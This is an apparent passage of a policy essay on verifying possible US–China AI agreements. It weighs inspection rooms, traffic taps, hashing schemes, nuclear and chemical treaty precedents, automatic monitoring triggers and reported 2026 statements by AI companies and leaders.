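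The evaluation room needs far stricter protection, because leaking even a few bits to the inspector could matter. It may hold only three racks, which makes such protection more practical. But putting a room at every data centre would create many places where security could fail, while sharing a few rooms would mean sending encrypted secrets between sites. Cankaya has not settled how to install each side's computers securely or how to power them, which matters because electrical current can also leak secrets.

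Spies could also exploit the hashes. An inspector can't reverse a hash, but can guess the text, hash the guess and see if it matches. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the inspector would need only about 200,000 guesses, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. With a chip as fast as those that mine bitcoin, a month of guessing could uncover ordinary text up to about seven tokens long. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing a hundred packets together, so that there are far too many possibilities to try.

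The greater risk is the inspector's own equipment. The taps read the host's traffic all day, and the computers in the room process its model weights and its customers' text. Either could contain a hidden transmitter, as the inspectors' equipment in Iraq allegedly did. A host under Cankaya's design would be better placed than Iraq was, because it would own the building, receive a copy of every outgoing signal and be able to check for radio transmissions. But a hostile state could build a replica of the whole arrangement at home and practise on it in secret until an attack worked. It could also recruit an inspector or a guard. As a precaution, Cankaya suggests forming teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

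## Would rival states and companies accept such inspections?

Guards, taps and sealed rooms are useful only if a government allows them on its territory. People who have studied arms control disagree about how likely that is, and about how much experience inspecting missiles and chemical plants applies to computers.

### The case for starting early

Optimists point out that the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other either. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* argues that the less rivals trust each other, the more they need verification, and that this is why the missile treaties survived.

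Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked at three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI rules would be no worse than those managed in nuclear arms control. He wants engineers to develop affordable ways of checking hardware without exposing what is on it. He also wants governments to set up a partial inspection system soon, with legal powers and precedents, so that they can quickly fill the gaps if they later want an agreement. Harack and colleagues (2025) took a similar view.

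The nuclear record supports starting work on verification early. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system of the nuclear test-ban treaty. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured the size of a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of such explosions had gone unratified for years, partly because of American doubts about verification. It entered into force in 1990 with new verification rules.

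*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) recommends doing the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and proposes exchanges between verification experts. For AI, each side could run several jobs on an openly published model and let the other try to identify them with its own probe. Neither would have to expose a model it wanted to protect.

Baker's conclusion may still be too hopeful. Successful treaties make inspections look easier to accept, because governments tend to sign when they think they can tolerate the inspections. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's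 wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

### Why better analysis may make hosts more cautious

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses the 1963 talks to argue that technical progress may not bring an AI agreement closer. He considers a fairly modest bargain in which the United States and China would declare any training run above an agreed size and let it be monitored. Both could go on developing AI, and each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

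An inspector might learn from chip inventories, network traffic and records of use how quickly the host could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did national-security work.

Daley also claims, more unusually, that better software for analysing the data would make the problem worse. A rival could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite pictures, power readings, publications and job advertisements. Suppose a host reports only how busy its 100,000 H100s are each month. The figure stays near 60 per cent for a year, rises to 95 per cent for three months and then falls back. A rival could guess that the host had trained a large model, estimate the extra computation at about 10²⁶ operations, and expect a new product soon. Old reports would also reveal more as the software improved.

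Daley expects this fear to reinforce itself. The host provides less data, so the inspector is less certain and asks for more access, which makes the host more worried about spying. Opponents at home can use the remaining doubt to demand still stricter checks. Something similar happened in the debate over a nuclear test ban. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but estimates of how well this works depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying.

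Daley's argument is persuasive for detailed logs and stored recordings, but weaker for an information barrier. A single yes-or-no answer to a question fixed in advance reveals at most one bit, however good the software that analyses it. That bit may still help a rival who already has other evidence, such as satellite pictures and job advertisements, but that evidence is available with or without a treaty. Better analysis can also reduce the amount of data an inspector needs, as Gargiulo and Kulp found with their current probe.

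His own remedy is close to an information barrier. He calls it filterability, meaning that the host can check what the inspectors' equipment collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that whether this would work against a hostile state is conjecture. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how several organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on their private data. This is useful evidence that the method works among willing partners. But none of the three was trying to steal from the others, so it is weak evidence of how the method would hold up against an intelligence agency.

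### Where a data centre differs from a missile base

Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and biotechnology plants from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so they are comparatively easy to monitor from a distance. A biotechnology plant's fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and the building may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. A large AI data centre is almost as conspicuous as a silo field, but its work is as mixed as a biotechnology plant's.

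An AI data centre's secrets are easier to steal and use than a nuclear weapons site's. A 100-gigabit connection can carry a trillion weights, at two bytes each, in under three minutes, and the thief then needs about 25 H100s to hold the model in memory. A thief can also copy a warhead design quickly, but using it takes plutonium, factories and years of work. A host could therefore reasonably demand a lower risk of leaks than the nuclear powers accepted. That demand matters most for devices that read the chips' traffic or measure their current closely, because an inspector can count servers without access to the weights.

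Enforcement is also weaker because models are easy to copy. A country that has put too many warheads on its missiles can remove them, but if inspectors discover a forbidden training run a month after it ended, the host may have already copied the model to several other places. Daley observes that such a system gives governments information but no warning. He wants monitoring during the run and a fast procedure for challenges, which would be very different from a few missile inspections a year.

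The technology also changes faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical treaty's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Scher and colleagues use a rate at which training methods improve threefold a year. If that rate held for eight years, the time the AVNG took to go from specifications to a demonstration, a developer could get the same result with about 1/6,500 of the computation. That pace may not last, but even three years of it would make a fixed limit on computation 27 times looser in practice. Daley says developers can also add abilities to a finished model without a new training run, by giving it more time to reason about each question.

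A treaty can leave such changes to a standing commission. START's commission dealt with the disputes over warhead covers, but slowly. An AI commission would have to work much faster, and each change would give both sides another chance to argue about access.

There is more precedent for inspecting private companies. Chemical companies had a commercial reason to accept foreign inspectors, because the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. An AI agreement might create a similar incentive by offering members easier access to chips. However, a chemical company mostly risks its own secrets, while a cloud company also holds those of thousands of customers, many of them abroad. The cloud company may have promised these customers that no outsider would see their data, and the customers would not take part in the negotiations.

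An inspectorate would also struggle to hire experts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. The people best able to recognise a disguised training run could earn several times as much from the companies they would be inspecting.

Another problem is that the evidence of a violation may itself be secret. Suppose a sealed probe flags a hall where an intelligence agency is running an unusual program on intercepted messages. The agency has not trained anything, but the easiest way to prove this is to show the program, which is what it most wants to hide. If the host is guilty, the best proof may be the forbidden model or the code that trained it, and an accuser who circulated either would spread what the agreement was meant to contain. Under New START,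 by contrast, an extra cone on a missile would have been evidence of cheating without revealing how the warhead worked.

The shared cluster that Baker and colleagues describe, or Cankaya's evaluation room, could be used to examine such evidence and release only a verdict. Other governments would have to take the verdict on trust, as they did with the confidential sampling at Parchin. This may be good enough for the two parties, but it would be less satisfactory if they wanted other countries to impose sanctions.

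NIPP, an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison with weapons, calling it a "category error" to treat AI as weapons that governments can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the real competition is over chips, factories, energy and talent. This is a good objection to a treaty limiting "AI" in general, but it is less convincing against a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips that inspectors can count. Nor does it rule out inspecting an ordinary industry, as happens under the chemical treaty. The objection is stronger if inspectors have to judge whether a model is dangerous, because the same cluster can train a medical model one week and a tool for cyberattacks the next.

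### Letting machines raise the alarm

In a study from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose relying less on inspectors' visits. A new international body would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked unusual or a member requested it. The same data would also trigger challenge inspections automatically, without anyone having to make an accusation.

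In a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other do. The database records what negotiators chose, but not how many violations the monitoring caught. The French enrichment plant is better evidence, because continuous readings there have replaced much of the inspectors' work.

Panda and McKeon complain that writers on AI treat two kinds of nuclear verification as interchangeable. The IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while treaties such as New START let rivals check each other's weapons. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would look more like New START. In the Uppsala database, bilateral treaties leave inspections to the parties themselves 95 per cent of the time. Two great powers might therefore prefer their own inspectors to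 a new international body, even though the body's findings would be harder to dismiss as partisan.

Negotiators would have to set the threshold for an automatic trigger. At the false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues chose for their power meter, 0.1 per cent a day, 200 honest sites would produce about 73 false alarms a year. Hosts would press for a less sensitive trigger, and suspicious rivals for a more sensitive one. They would have this political argument while drafting the treaty, which is probably better than having it when a particular government stands accused.

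Another study from the centre, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), suggests that politics affects the strength of inspections more than the danger of the weapon does. It scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification, with extra weight for how far inspectors could go, how many checks there were, whether inspections started automatically and how much of a weapon's life they covered.

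| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights over members' territory) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |

The treaty on germ weapons scores about a third as high as the one on medium-range missiles, though germ weapons are hardly safer. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since the United States and the Soviet Union each had the motive and the means to insist on strict checks. The Iran deal fits this explanation badly, because its inspections applied only to Iran, which accepted them in return for relief from sanctions. A strong incentive can apparently partly substitute for symmetry. The exact scores also depend on weights that the researchers chose, which readers can change in the online tool.

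For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events to be easier to agree on than deep access to systems and training data. That would favour counting chips and metering power over Cankaya's taps. But inspectors would then have to rely on lighter checks that may be too weak for some tasks, such as enforcing a limit on the size of a single training run.

### What tests could settle

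Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can measure, such as how much a filtered current recording reveals about a model, how often an honest re-run gives a different answer, and how many disguised training runs a meter misses. Daley suggests that both sides agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test, and that independent teams repeat the experiments. He would publish some results and give the more sensitive ones to a panel that both sides trust, so that the published results do not show people how to cheat.

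Suppose such tests showed that a monitoring system had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden run within a week, and a 1 per cent chance each year of leaking a valuable model. Two governments could accept both figures and still disagree about whether to sign, because one might fear an unrestrained race more than a leak, while the other might find a 10 per cent chance of missing a violation intolerable.

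Panda and McKeon warn against judging an inspection system by its worst case alone, though they acknowledge that governments find worst cases harder to ignore as the possible consequences grow. The system's failures should be compared with what would happen without it. A government that rejects a 90 per cent chance of detection may have to rely on satellites and spies alone. Inspections compare less favourably if they also leak secrets, since refusing to sign at least keeps foreign equipment out of the data centres.

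Neither tests nor a greater tolerance of risk would resolve the disagreement over whether a lead in AI lasts, because that is a factual question about the future and governments have to act on a guess. Daley's bargain depends on neither country expecting a small, temporary lead to become a permanent advantage. If the leading country does expect that, warning the other side only helps it catch up.

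### What companies and governments have said

Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo works on verification technology and has an interest in the request, but the letter suggests that the companies would not oppose all monitoring.

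In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. These pledges are weak evidence that either company would accept treaty inspectors. A company can choose evaluators it trusts and bind them with contracts, whereas treaty inspectors might answer to a rival government.

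China has already shown that it distrusts American monitoring technology. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. The summons suggests that it would be hard to convince China that chip tracking was a neutral treaty tool while the United States also wanted it for export controls. China might still accept a device that it had helped to design and could take apart.

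In the week of the two leaders' November summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An honest Chinese declaration of every chip and its location would help American officials find gaps in the restrictions, so China would probably want protection against that use before letting anyone count its chips.

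President Trump has been reluctant for the reason Daley describes. In September he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a further dialogue in November. But Trump told reporters that the United States was leading by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

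Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, sounded more willing before the next summit. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

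After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Udinmwen points out that the two governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Checking compliance would be harder than counting chips, because an inspector would need to know how a military command makes its decisions.

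During the same visit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is also unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue session planned for November, and neither government seems to have published any results.

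Neither leader has publicly offered to admit inspectors to a data centre. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange testing methods, which would be the closest step so far to the expert contacts that Panda and McKeon recommend. However, testing one's own model for dangerous abilities requires much less access than checking what a rival's chips are doing.
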